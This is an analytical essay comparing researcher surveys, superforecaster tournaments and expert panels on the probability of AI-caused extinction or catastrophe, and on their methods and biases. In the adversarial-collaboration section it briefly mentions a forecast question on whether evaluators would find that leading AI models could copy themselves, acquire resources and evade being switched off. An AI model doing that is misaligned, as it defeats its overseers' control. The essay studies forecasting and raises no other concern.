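In 2025, O'Donovan and colleagues at University College London published a survey of AI researchers with 53% more respondents than AI Impacts' 2023 survey. AI Impacts considers the London survey weaker because about 4% of the people invited responded, compared with 15% for its own. It adds that the London team did not choose the survey population transparently, does not appear to report efforts to reduce or measure non-response bias, and seems to have excluded 20% of the completed surveys. AI Impacts is judging another team's survey against its own, but the response rate alone is enough reason not to assume that the larger group of respondents is more typical.

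The London team instead used open questions to let researchers name their own concerns, and they object to asking researchers for such probabilities at all. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report, describes what is evidently the same survey, with more than 4,000 participants. Only 3% of those who answered an open question named existential risk as their main concern.

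The contrast between 3% and the AI Impacts figures may come from the surveys asking different questions of people with similar views. A researcher can give extinction a 10% chance and still name misinformation first, because misinformation is already happening. AI Impacts' respondents ranked their worries in much the same way. In 2023, 86% of them thought the spread of false information deserved substantial or extreme concern, a higher share than for any other danger on the list.

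Grace concedes that researchers' probability forecasts are probably unreliable, but argues that any policy on AI already depends on guesses about the future, and that the guesses of many fairly well-informed people are often better than the unstated guesses of whoever makes the decision. Her argument supports asking researchers for probabilities but doesn't justify quoting their answers as measurements, and she recommends treating them as rough estimates.

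### Who paid for the survey?

Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* criticised AI Impacts for its framing of the 2023 survey and its links to effective altruism, a movement that has directed substantial funding towards reducing the risk from AI. The article followed headlines reporting that researchers saw a 5% chance of AI wiping out humanity. Grace told the magazine that "people are interested in what AI researchers think about these things".

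The headlines oversimplified the result, which is a fault in the reporting more than in the sample. The researchers disagreed widely, and the question covered permanent disempowerment as well as extinction.

Grace and colleagues report that the survey was funded by Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, both of which have supported work on AI risk. In the AI Impacts FAQ, Grace says she has little incentive to please anyone in particular because funding for such surveys has been easy to find. Much of the money goes to the respondents. She argues that it would be odd to spend $100,000 on reducing non-response bias and then reintroduce bias out of a sense of obligation to the funders.

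This convincingly answers the charge that the surveyors slanted the results on purpose, but it is a weaker answer to the suspicion that people who take AI risk seriously will, in good faith, write questions that draw attention to it. Outsiders can inspect the better safeguards against this. Grace and colleagues registered their analysis in advance, published the anonymised data, tested new questions in interviews with AI researchers and students, and put several versions of the extinction question to random groups. A sceptic can criticise the survey by pointing to differences between the answers to those versions, such as the jump from 5% to 10%.

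### The survey of December 2024

AI Impacts ran its fourth survey in December 2024 and published it in September 2026. According to Portfolio, the surveyors wrote to 19,874 addresses of people who had published at the same six venues in 2023. They received 2,052 answers, a response rate of 10%. They then removed people they had invited by mistake, which left 1,580.

Those removals amount to 23% of the answers, so many of the people invited probably did not belong on the list. The response rate among researchers who did belong is therefore uncertain, and is 10% only if they were as likely to answer as the people invited in error.

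The median for extinction or severe disempowerment was 10%, twice the 2023 figure, and the mean was 18.3%. The doubling overstates the change, for the same reason that the medians of two similar questions differed in 2023. Across all three versions of the question, the share of respondents who gave at least 10% rose from about 47% to 51%. The mean for the general question rose by about two percentage points.

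Even this small rise may not reflect a change of opinion. The response rate had fallen by a third, and the rise would appear if researchers whose estimates were 10% or higher had become a fifth more likely to reply relative to the others. Views on the pace of AI progress changed little. The share who preferred slower progress went from 35% in 2023 to 34% in 2024, although the share who wanted it "much slower" rose from 5% to 9%.

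In *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, the commentator Richard Hanania points out that a quarter of the respondents in 2024 put the risk at 1% or lower, and a quarter put it at 25% or higher. He concludes that the field can't agree on anything. With views this far apart, even a perfectly representative survey would produce a median that most researchers reject.

The surveyors warn that staff at the companies building the most advanced AI are probably under-represented, because those companies publish less and less at the six venues. No test of non-response can detect this gap, since people who don't publish at those venues are never invited and so don't count as non-respondents. The agreement between industry and academic respondents in 2023 is only slightly reassuring on this point, because researchers at any company that publishes its work counted as industry.

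## What happened when specialists and superforecasters judged the same risks?

In 2022, specialists and superforecasters spent four months judging the same risks and arguing about them. At the end, the median estimate for human extinction caused by AI by 2100 was 3% among AI specialists and 0.38% among superforecasters. Participants could win money for persuading each other, but few changed their minds. Everyone answered identical questions, so differences in wording can't explain the gap. But a later experiment with the public suggests that the wording could have greatly affected both numbers.

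### How the tournament worked

Before 2022, people who needed estimates of catastrophic risk often took them from *The Precipice* (2020), in which the philosopher Toby Ord gave his own. In *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), Karger, an economist who helped run the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament for the Forecasting Research Institute, said the organisers wanted to know whether specialists would give similar estimates to Ord's. The organisers spent about six months on definitions. They defined extinction as a world population below 5,000, and a catastrophe as the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years.

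The tournament had 169 participants, about half of them superforecasters. Everyone estimated the main risks for 2030, 2050 and 2100. They also answered a random selection of 45 shorter-range questions, such as how much would be spent on the largest AI training run by 2024.

Participants first made their forecasts alone. They then discussed them in teams made up entirely of specialists or entirely of superforecasters. Next, the organisers merged the teams so that specialists and superforecasters had to argue with each other. Finally, each team saw what the other teams had forecast. Participants could revise their forecasts at every stage and had to explain them, which produced more than five million words of reasoning.

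Teammates voted on who had given the most useful comments and explanations, and the winners received cash. The institute also promised prizes for accuracy on questions about 2024 and 2030. For later dates, it rewarded people for predicting the other participants' answers, because it could not score forecasts for dates as distant as 2100 soon enough to award prizes.

### The estimates

The medians in the table come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* and the discussion below it, the Karger interview, Rose Hadshar's summary of the AI forecasts, written with the institute, and Clancy (2024), *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks*. The two rows on all causes cover every specialist, and the other rows cover only specialists in the relevant field.

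| Event by 2100 | Superforecasters | Specialists | Specialists' estimate ÷ superforecasters' |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction from any cause | 1% | 6% | 6 |
| Extinction caused by AI | 0.38% | 3% | 8 |
| Extinction caused by nuclear war | 0.074% | 0.55% | 7 |
| Extinction from causes outside human control, such as asteroids | 0.0043% | 0.004% | 0.9 |
| Catastrophe from any cause | 9% | 20% | 2 |
| Catastrophe caused by AI | 2.13% | 12% | 6 |
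| Engineered pathogen kills over 1% of humanity | 4% | 10.25% | 3 |
| Natural pathogen kills over 1% of humanity | 3.62% | 8.14% | 2 |

The specialists and superforecasters agreed almost exactly on the risk from asteroids and similar dangers, where geology and astronomy supply a record. But a good record doesn't guarantee agreement. People have long experience of natural pandemics, and the specialists still thought a large one more than twice as likely as the superforecasters did.

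The gap on AI was proportionally much wider for earlier dates. The specialists' median for extinction by 2030 was 0.02%, which was 200 times the superforecasters' 0.0001%. Their median was 37 times as high for extinction by 2050 and 8 times as high for extinction by 2100.

Specialists in other fields were also more worried about AI than the superforecasters were. The median estimate of the probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 was 2% among specialists in nuclear and biological risk and 4.75% among people who study existential risk in general. Expertise in AI can't be the main reason for the gap, because the nuclear and biological specialists had no obvious advantage over superforecasters in understanding AI, yet their estimate was five times as high.

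Chance is also an unlikely explanation. A commenter on the institute's announcement notes that, for extinction from any cause, the upper end of the 95% confidence interval was only about twice the lower end for superforecasters, three times for specialists in particular fields, and five times for those who study existential risk in general. These intervals show how precisely the tournament measured each group's median. They don't show how unsure individual forecasters were or correct for who took part.

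The groups agreed more about AI technology than about its consequences. The specialists' median date for advanced AI, which the organisers defined by a long list of capabilities, was 2046, and the superforecasters' was 2060. But the specialists gave a 25% chance that the world economy would grow by more than 15% in a single year before 2100, while the superforecasters gave only 2% to 3%. In the written discussions, the less worried participants expected regulation to restrain AI and people to avoid handing control to risky systems. Some pointed out that killing everyone would be very hard, because millions of people live in remote places. That objection is much more relevant to a question about fewer than 5,000 people surviving than to one about a tenth of humanity dying.

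After the tournament, the institute asked participants to assume that AGI had arrived by 2070. Hadshar reports that among those who answered, the superforecasters' estimate of extinction by 2100 more than quadrupled, from 0.225% to 1%, and the AI specialists' tripled, from 2% to 6%. But the new question didn't name a cause of extinction, and 1% and 6% are the medians the two groups had already given for extinction from any cause, so assuming AGI may not have raised their estimates at all. The specialists' estimate was still six times the superforecasters', so doubts about whether AGI will arrive can't explain most of the disagreement.

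The superforecasters did not dismiss AI risk, despite their low estimates. When asked how they would divide an extra $10,000 or the time of 100 new researchers among the dangers, both they and the specialists gave the largest share to AI.

### How little the groups moved

Before any discussion, the AI specialists' median for AI-caused extinction by 2100 was 6% and the superforecasters' was 0.5%. By the end, the medians were 3% and 0.38%. The gap halved in percentage points, but the ratio fell only from 12 to 8. The gap narrowed only because the specialists' median fell, since the superforecasters' median also fell, moving away from the specialists'.

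Karger puts little weight on even this much convergence. It passes a standard test of statistical significance, but the test assumes the forecasts are independent, and teammates had influenced each other. He adds that news during the tournament may have reassured the specialists. Dropouts may also have contributed, since a group's median can fall when people leave, even if nobody changes their mind. According to a commenter who cites the full report, 51% of the specialists and 19% of the superforecasters dropped out.

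The quality of the discussion varied. Karger describes a specialist who based a forecast on Ord's book, and a superforecaster who replied that this was one philosopher's opinion and not evidence. Such exchanges made no progress, but on other questions people pointed out facts that their opponents had missed, and the opponents accepted them. One participant recalled waiting more than a week for replies and forgetting the details of the question in the meantime. Another wished for calls where people could question each other's assumptions. The organisers provided only an online platform, and no one guided the arguments towards the main points of disagreement. Four months of written comments changed few minds, but better discussion might have changed more.

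### Who took part

The superforecasters had earned their title in earlier tournaments run by the psychologist Philip Tetlock, one of the organisers. Choosing the specialists required more judgement. Two analysts classified the applicants by their publications and work history, and a third person helped settle disagreements.

About 42% of the specialists and 9% of the superforecasters had attended an effective altruism meetup. Attending a meetup is a weak tie to the movement, and some people may have gone because of their work. But a random sample of AI, nuclear and biological researchers would almost certainly include far fewer attendees.

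AI Impacts' *AI Risk Surveys* (2023) reports that Zach Stein-Perlman, a researcher in AI forecasting, was invited to take part as an AI expert although he was not one. The invitation suggests that the organisers invited a wide range of people, which is understandable given how hard it was to find specialists willing to spend months on the project. It doesn't prove that the final results counted anyone wrongly, because the analysts could still reclassify applicants.

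Only 29 AI specialists answered the question on extinction, so a few people could have shifted the median, which was the fifteenth-lowest answer. Replacing five of the most worried with five people who saw no danger would have moved it to what is now the tenth-lowest answer. Even weak selection could produce a gap of this size. In the earlier model, the same weak selection that could turn 5% into 30% would turn 0.38% into about 3%.

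Selection may also have led the tournament to understate the gap between specialists and superforecasters, if many people declined for reasons related to their views on the risks. Three superforecasters told Karger that they wouldn't take part because they thought the specialists were simply wrong. Some of the most worried specialists may have declined because they preferred to spend the time reducing the risks. Karger worries less about the specialists because their estimates resemble those in earlier surveys, but surveys that attracted the same kinds of people would agree whether or not those people were typical.

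### From 5% to 1 in 15 million

The institute also questioned several hundred members of the public, recruited through Prolific, a website for paid research participants. Their median estimates of the chance of extinction by 2100 were 2% from AI and 5% from any cause. Both were between the superforecasters' and the specialists' medians.

The researchers then showed the same people eight or ten unlikely events with their known odds and asked again. The medians fell to 1 in 30 million for AI and 1 in 15 million for all causes. The all-cause median is 750,000 times lower than 5%, a much larger difference than the eightfold gap between superforecasters and AI specialists.

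The cause of the fall is unclear. Commenters on the institute's announcement point out that the new version used odds, such as 1 in 1,000, while the old one used percentages. Someone who thinks an event is possible but very unlikely may type 1% when asked for a percentage and choose one in a million when asked for odds. In follow-up work, the researchers removed the lowest odds from the list of examples, and several people chose the lowest that remained. They seem to have wanted the least likely option shown, with no particular number in mind.

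The lower answers aren't clearly better. Superforecasters and specialists agreed that asteroids and other causes outside human control carry a risk of about 1 in 25,000 by 2100. If they are right, the risk from all causes can't be as low as 1 in 15 million. But knowing the odds of other events can also improve an estimate. During the interview, Karger asked Luisa Rodriguez for the chance that an American dies from a bee or wasp sting. She guessed less than one in a million. After learning that the figure for lightning was about 1 in 300,000, she raised her guess to 1 in 70,000, close to the true figure of about 1 in 50,000.

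When Karger spoke in 2024, the institute had not yet tried the experiment on superforecasters or specialists. One of its employees, commenting in a personal capacity, expected a smaller effect on both, because many specialists already had a view and superforecasters are more used to probabilities. The superforecasters had put extinction from AI by 2030 at one in a million, so they were evidently able to give very small numbers in the percentage format. The specialists may have been more exposed to the effect, because the tournament's background material listed earlier estimates of AI risk, several of them 5%.

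Even a much smaller effect would matter. A commenter imagined that asking for odds lowered the superforecasters' estimates by a factor of 1,000 and the specialists' by 10,000. The estimated risk of extinction from AI would then be 0.00038% for superforecasters and 0.0003% for specialists, making the specialists the less worried group. Nothing suggests that this would happen, but until someone runs the experiment, the tournament is better evidence that the groups differ than that either group's estimate is roughly right.

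### A longer argument among 22 people

The institute next ran an adversarial collaboration, a study in which people who disagree work together to find out why. It published the results in 2024 as *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, and they appeared in the journal *Risk Analysis* in 2025 as Rosenberg's *Belief updating in AI-risk debates*. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes 22 participants, chosen because they disagreed. Those in the concerned group were specialists, and the sceptics were mainly superforecasters.

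The specialists and superforecasters estimated the chance that AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100. Matthews (2024) explained in Vox that this included extinction as well as a collapse that keeps the population below a million, or the economy below 1% of its present size, for at least a million years.

The concerned group started at a median estimate of 25% and the sceptics at 0.1%. After participants had spent perhaps 50 to 100 hours on the subject, the medians were 20% and 0.12%. The concerned group's median was still more than 160 times the sceptics'.

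One of the four explanations the researchers considered was that people had not engaged properly with the other side, a common criticism of the tournament. Karger thinks the collaboration counts against this, because by the end the participants largely understood each other's arguments. He is judging his own project, but he invites readers to check the published arguments. Someone could still object that 100 hours was too few and 1,000 would have worked, but participants' views have changed so little that there is little reason to expect it.

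Another explanation was that the groups disagreed about what would happen in the next few years, in which case they would soon learn who was right. Participants looked for questions that would be settled by 2030 and said how each possible answer would change their estimates. The best question they found was expected to close only about one percentage point of the gap.

For example, one question was whether an independent body such as METR, which tests AI systems, would conclude by 2030 that the best models could copy themselves, acquire resources and evade being switched off. The sceptics said that such a finding would raise their estimate from 0.1% to 1%. But they thought the chance of this was only about 1%, so they did not expect to change their minds. Without such a finding, their estimate would barely fall, because they already expected there to be none.

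The collaboration found more support for the idea that the groups disagree about the longer run. Both thought AI would probably outperform humans in at least 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100 (90% among sceptics, 88% in the concerned group). They also gave fairly similar probabilities, 30% and 40%, that AI would severely harm humanity within 1,000 years. Karger concludes that much of the dispute is about when AI becomes dangerous.

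He may be right, but the 1,000-year question also covered a wider range of harms, including large falls in population and wellbeing that stop short of an existential catastrophe. If the sceptics' 30% were spread evenly over the 1,000 years, the chance of such harm before 2100 would be about 2.3%, but they put the chance of an existential catastrophe by then at 0.12%. So they must have expected the danger to come later, take milder forms, or both.

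Karger thinks the evidence also supports the remaining explanation, that the groups have different general views of the world. Some people think societies are fragile, and others expect governments and companies to notice a danger and respond. Either view would affect a person's estimates for many risks besides AI.

### Too pessimistic or too reliant on the past?

The institute found that tournament participants who gave higher estimates for AI also tended to give higher ones for nuclear weapons and disease, which fits the idea of a general outlook. Clancy, an economist at the funder Open Philanthropy, leans towards the superforecasters partly for this reason. If specialists' pessimism extends to subjects unrelated to their work, it probably doesn't come from what they know about their own field.

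This correlation is a good reason to doubt that a high estimate reflects special knowledge, but a weaker reason to prefer a low one. Participants who were relaxed about AI also tended to be relaxed about nuclear weapons and disease, which most superforecasters don't study either. The correlation may also be justified, because AI could help someone make a biological weapon, and an incompetent government would handle every danger badly.

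Karger and colleagues suggest, less charitably, that participants may have failed to agree because people look for evidence that confirms their views, and do so more freely when the event is too far off for anyone to prove them wrong. In support, they report that strong proponents of AI risk made extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the near future, and overestimated how high other people's long-range forecasts would be.

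In his interview, Karger gave a more innocent explanation for the similar short-range forecasts. Slow growth and the beginning of exponential growth look much alike, so people who honestly expect very different futures could agree about the next two years. The proponents' mistakes about other people's views are harder to explain this way, but someone who talks mostly to worried colleagues could make them without weighing the evidence unfairly.

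The case against the superforecasters is that they rely on how often things have happened before, which is little help with a technology that has no precedent. They may also have known too little about AI. Their median forecast for the cost of the largest training run by 2024 was $35 million, while the specialists' was $65 million. Karger expected both to prove too low, especially the superforecasters'. The institute later scored 38 short-range questions, and *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that the groups were about equally accurate overall.

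The superforecasters' low estimates are harder to attribute to not having heard the case for concern. Field found that the researchers least familiar with AI safety were the least worried, which might suggest that more exposure would raise low estimates. But the sceptics in the adversarial collaboration spent weeks of working time on the subject with people who thought the risk was 25%, and their median rose by 0.02 percentage points. They had understood the arguments and rejected them, though they could still have misjudged the technology.

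### Would faster science do more good than harm?

Whether we use the specialists' estimates or the superforecasters' can decide a practical question. Clancy asked whether society should speed up science, which makes people richer and healthier but may also let a small group engineer a deadly virus sooner. He assumed that the annual risk of a biological disaster would jump once the technology was good enough, and that faster science would bring that jump forward. He then compared the extra harm with the benefits science has brought in the past.

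If the new dangers would cause more deaths but not threaten civilisation, Clancy finds faster science worthwhile whichever group's forecasts he uses. He calculates that it is worthwhile as long as those dangers are expected to kill less than about 0.15% of the population a year, roughly 12 million people today. The annual death rate he derives from the specialists' forecasts is 20 times the rate he derives from the superforecasters', but both are well below that limit.

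The answer changes when he includes the end of civilisation. He estimates that the specialists' forecasts imply an annual risk of this 140 times the superforecasters'. In one version of his model, the specialists' forecasts imply that faster science is a mistake for anyone who values the long-run future at more than 100 years of present-day human welfare. If the expected loss from extinction is its probability multiplied by the value of the future, the superforecasters' lower risk would raise that threshold to roughly 14,000 years.

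The specialists' probability for an engineered pandemic that kills 1% of humanity by 2100 was only about two and a half times the superforecasters'. The factor of 140 arises where participants had to choose among tiny probabilities, and a different format might change those answers most.

Karger advises people who face such decisions to run the calculation with each group's numbers. If the answer stays the same, they don't need to decide whom to trust. If it changes, as it does for Clancy once extinction is included, he thinks they should be uncertain about the decision. Averaging the two groups' estimates wouldn't remove the uncertainty, because the true risk could be higher than the specialists' or lower than the superforecasters'.

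## Which group has been more accurate so far?

Neither specialists nor superforecasters have been clearly more accurate so far. On the questions from the 2022 tournament that now have answers, the two groups' overall scores were almost identical. Both groups underestimated progress in AI and overestimated progress in climate technology. Superforecasters made the larger error on AI, and specialists made the larger error on climate technology. These results are useful evidence about who can forecast technology a few years ahead, but an estimate of catastrophe also depends on premises that nobody has been able to score.

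### How to score a probability

Someone who gives an event a 10% chance hasn't been proved wrong if it happens, so we need a way to score forecasts by degree. The usual measure for yes-or-no questions is the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, with the outcome set to 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. Suppose one person says 2% and another says 10%. If the event happens, the first scores 0.96 and the second 0.81. If it doesn't, the first scores 0.0004 and the second 0.01.

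The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, which means that people get the best score they can expect by reporting what they really believe. If someone believes the probability is q but reports p, their expected score is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The last term does not depend on the report, so the expected score is lowest when p equals q. A person who exaggerates a danger to attract attention, or plays it down to reassure people, should expect a worse score. This deters them only if the question is resolved while they still care about the score.

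It takes many questions about rare events to tell good forecasters from bad ones. If the true chance in the example is 10%, the person who said 2% will get the better score on a single question nine times out of ten. Even after 38 independent questions like it, that person has about a 25% chance of having the better overall score. The problem is far worse for extinction. The tournament's specialists gave AI a 0.02% chance of causing extinction by 2030, and the superforecasters gave it 0.0001%. If AI hasn't caused extinction by then, the two groups' Brier scores on that question will differ by 0.00000004.

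### Where the doubt about specialists comes from

Much of the doubt about expert forecasts goes back to Philip Tetlock's *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), which predates his work on superforecasters. Over about two decades, Tetlock collected forecasts from 284 people who made their living by commenting or advising on politics and economics, and compared them with what happened. The experts did worse than crude statistical extrapolation, a result that *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, the report on an early AI Impacts survey, cites as a reason to doubt experts on AI. The political experts also did about as well outside their specialties as inside them.

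Tetlock found that the accuracy of experts' forecasts depended more on how they thought than on what they had studied. Borrowing terms from the philosopher Isaiah Berlin, he called experts who explained everything through one big idea "hedgehogs" and those who drew on several ideas and doubted them all "foxes". Hedgehogs made worse forecasts than foxes. They did especially badly on long-range questions within their own specialty, perhaps because they knew enough to construct a convincing story.

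This is a reason to be cautious about advocates, who often take up a cause because one idea has persuaded them. But it applies to both sides. A researcher with a single theory of why advanced AI must end in disaster is as much a hedgehog as one with a single theory of why it can't. Some advocates are also foxes who reached a strong conclusion from many separate considerations.

*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) also gives a reason to expect better forecasts from AI experts. Individual breakthroughs are unpredictable, but long-term progress in fields such as computer hardware and solar energy has been very regular. An expert could extrapolate a similar trend in AI, while political events offer fewer trends to extrapolate.

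Little data directly compares superforecasters with domain experts, although Tetlock's later work is often taken to show that superforecasters are more accurate. *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts*, a review of the evidence, finds that some people forecast much better than most, but that it is unclear whether good general forecasters outperform experts in fields where expertise is easy to recognise. The best-known claim, that superforecasters beat intelligence analysts by 30%, comes from comparing a carefully weighted pool of forecasts with prices in a market where the analysts traded. Some of that lead may have come from the pooling method rather than the forecasters' skill.

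### The tournament's first results

The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports the outcomes of 38 of the tournament's 172 questions. The 38 questions covered AI, bioweapons, nuclear weapons, renewable energy and carbon capture.

The most and least accurate groups of participants were only 0.18 standard deviations apart, a difference small enough to be due to chance. A sample of educated members of the public did much worse, scoring 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, which would put them at about the 3rd percentile. So having either subject knowledge or forecasting skill improved accuracy a great deal, and by about the same amount.

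Individual participants nevertheless did no better than two simple rules, predicting no change and extending the current trend. The institute explains that many questions were about unlikely events, which didn't happen, or quantities that change slowly. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, but even the median didn't beat extending the trend. Tetlock's experts had also done worse than extrapolation.

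The groups differed more on AI. The table gives the probability that each assigned to the result AI systems actually achieved.

| Result | Specialists | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU, multiple-choice questions on many academic subjects | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 43.5% | 20.1% |
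| Gold-level performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

If we treat each row of the table as a yes-or-no question, the specialists' average Brier score is 0.58 and the superforecasters' is 0.82. The specialists did clearly better, although both groups did badly. These results are weaker evidence than four questions would normally provide, because the same rapid improvement in language models lay behind all of them, and someone who underestimated it would have got all four wrong.

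An earlier experiment had a similar result. In 2021, Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher, began collecting forecasts of AI benchmark scores. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), superforecasters from the company Hypermind underestimated progress by the widest margin. AI researchers also underestimated it, but their forecasts had improved by the second year, while the superforecasters' were still too low. The best-calibrated forecasts came from Steinhardt and the crowd on Metaculus, a public forecasting website. Metaculus is open to people outside AI research, so the result doesn't simply favour specialists.

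On climate technology, both groups instead overestimated progress. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024. The median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median specialist $3.50. Machines captured 0.01 million tonnes of carbon dioxide directly from the air that year, while superforecasters had forecast 0.32 million and specialists 0.60 million.

The specialists expected faster change than the superforecasters did in both AI and climate technology. They were more accurate on AI, where change was fast, and less accurate on climate technology, where it was slow. One explanation is that AI specialists understood their subject better. Another is that specialists in general expect a lot from the technology they work on, perhaps because enthusiasm drew them into the field, and that high expectations happened to be right for AI. Two fields are too few to decide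 between these explanations.

The institute also compared participants' short-range accuracy with their estimates of various risks by 2100, and the correlations were all close to zero. Thirty-eight questions measure forecasting skill only roughly, so a moderate relationship could have gone unnoticed. Still, the tournament provides no support for the claim that the best forecasters tend to give either higher or lower estimates of extinction risk.

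### A panel that answers every month

In June 2025 the institute began a larger test, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which puts new questions to the same people about once a month and will run for at least three years. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes the first three rounds. The panel included 339 experts from computer science, economics, the AI industry and AI policy, along with 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public, mostly people who had put a lot of effort into the institute's earlier studies.

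The experts came from lists of highly cited researchers, people who wrote top-rated conference papers, contributors to leading AI models and staff at policy institutes. Those invited could recommend others. Experts receive $2,000 for a full year, and all participants can win prizes under proper scoring rules once the answers are known.

About 7% of the people on the main lists took part, so the warnings about non-response apply here too. Murphy and colleagues found that 28% of respondents had ties to effective altruism, compared with 14% of those originally invited. Staff of the top AI companies made up 8% of respondents and 18% of invitees. Weighting the answers to correct these imbalances barely changed the results. This is a better check than weighting by sex or region, because ties to effective altruism are closely related to opinions about AI. But the first three rounds were mainly about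 AI's progress and use, and these ties might matter more for a question about catastrophe.

In those rounds, the answers of specialists and superforecasters were statistically indistinguishable in 69% of the forecasts that could be read as predicting more or less AI progress. Superforecasters expected less progress than specialists in 26% and more in 4%. The public expected less progress than specialists in 71%. The four categories of expert hardly differed from one another.

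The table shows some of the larger differences between the groups, including two from rounds held in spring 2026.

| Forecast (medians) | Specialists | Superforecasters | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of US ride-hailing trips in autonomous vehicles, 2030 | 20% | 8% | 12% |
| Share of sales of newly approved US drugs that come from AI-discovered drugs, 2040 | 25% | 45% | 15% |
| Year in which AI can do eight-hour software tasks with 80% success | 2030 | 2028 | 2037 |
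| AI causes at least 50 deaths or $100 billion of damage by 2050 | 62% | 70% | 35% |

The superforecasters seem to have changed their minds about AI more than the specialists have. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports answers to a question, asked in the first round and again nine months later, about how AI's impact by 2040 will compare with that of earlier technologies. Among people who answered both times, the superforecasters' average rose by 0.39 points on a ten-point scale and the specialists' by 0.20. The superforecasters' median date for AGI, if it arrives this century, is now 2047, three years earlier than the specialists'.

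One widely reported result from the panel was misleading. The first account of the survey stated that the average expert saw a 23% chance of "rapid" AI progress by 2030. In fact, respondents had estimated what percentage of the panel would choose "rapid" in 2030 as the best description of events. An expert who was certain that 23% would choose "rapid" and most of the others "moderate" would see no chance of "rapid" being the majority view. The Forecasting Research Institute revised its report after readers pointed this out, according to the discussion below its *Introducing LEAP*.

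### The forecasts for 2026

The panel's forecasts for 2026 have so far tended to be too low. In late 2025, the median specialist expected the best AI system to solve 14% of the hard problems on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark, in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% after the survey closed, about five years ahead of the 2030 forecast.

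A reader's comment below the institute's post makes this look less dramatic. The test had only 15 hard problems, so each was worth nearly seven percentage points. GPT-5.2 solved five. The four best earlier systems had solved one each, and three different problems between them. The specialists' forecast for 2026 was about three problems too low.

In April and May 2026, the institute asked how long a software task AI would be able to complete with 80% success by the end of the year, measured by the time a skilled person needs. The median forecasts were 3.4 hours for specialists, 3.5 for superforecasters and 3 for the public. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened. On 8 May, before it closed, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. The public's forecast was already too low, and more than seven months remained in which AI could exceed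 the other two.

But forecasters don't always underestimate AI progress. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* examined a different survey and found the median forecasts about right on two benchmarks, including FrontierMath, a set of very difficult math problems, and fairly close on two more. The exception was Cybench, a test of hacking skills, where the median was 20 percentage points too low. Epoch AI suspects that some respondents based their forecasts on how hard the test sounded instead of extending the existing trend.

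### From AI progress to catastrophe

Between 19 May and 10 June 2026, the institute asked the panel for the probability that AI causes a catastrophe in which more than 10% of humanity dies within five years. It asked people to assume either slow progress up to 2030, with AI remaining a capable assistant, or rapid progress, with AI matching or surpassing the best people at both mental and physical tasks. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives the specialists' medians:

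| Progress up to 2030 | Catastrophe by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters put the chance of the same kind of catastrophe by 2100 at 2.13%, and AI specialists put it at 12%. The 2026 specialists' estimates are close to the first figure for slow AI progress and to the second for rapid progress. Expectations about the speed of progress can therefore change an estimate about as much as the choice of group did. If the superforecasters' estimate was low mainly because they expected slow progress, their poor record of forecasting AI benchmarks would be a good reason to raise it.

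In the adversarial collaboration, the sceptics were already 90% sure that AI would outperform people in nearly all economically relevant fields by 2100, about as sure as the concerned group. Even if all of the 0.12% risk they gave for an existential catastrophe came from such AI, raising the 90% to 100% would increase that risk only to 0.13%, still far below the concerned group's 20%. This suggests that nearly all of the disagreement was about what such AI would do and whether people could stop it, and benchmark scores don't measure either of these.

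Speed could still matter in another way, since faster progress leaves less time to develop safeguards or pass laws. Both optimists and pessimists in the 2026 survey gave this reason for their higher estimates under rapid progress. Another argument for giving the superforecasters less weight is more general. If they underestimated AI because they relied too much on the past, the same habit may have lowered their estimates of the danger. This is plausible, but relying on the past has served forecasters well on other dangers. Lugar's specialists expected four new nuclear powers and at most one emerged, and the H5N1 outbreak that worried the flu experts did not happen within the three years their forecasts covered.

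Atanasov and Himmelstein (2023) review ways to identify skilled forecasters when questions will take years to resolve. One way is to compare each person's forecasts with other people's, on the assumption that the crowd will usually be close to the truth. This could identify a careless individual, but it can't settle a dispute between two crowds, because the choice of crowd for comparison would largely determine which side looked skilled.

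Questions about harm and government responses would test more of the disputed premises, but only if the groups' forecasts differ. Specialists and superforecasters gave almost the same forecasts for when AI might first cause at least 50 deaths or $100 billion of damage, so the outcome will do little to show which group to trust. Both groups also saw a 50% chance that the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union would restrict the initial release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. In June 2026, the US government suspended foreigners' access to two Anthropic models, but this didn't count as restricting an initial release because the models had already been released.

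The groups do disagree about one question that will have an answer in 2030, which is also about AI progress. In the tournament, specialists gave a 9% chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists, and superforecasters gave 1%.

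## How can motivated reasoning be told apart from honest disagreement?

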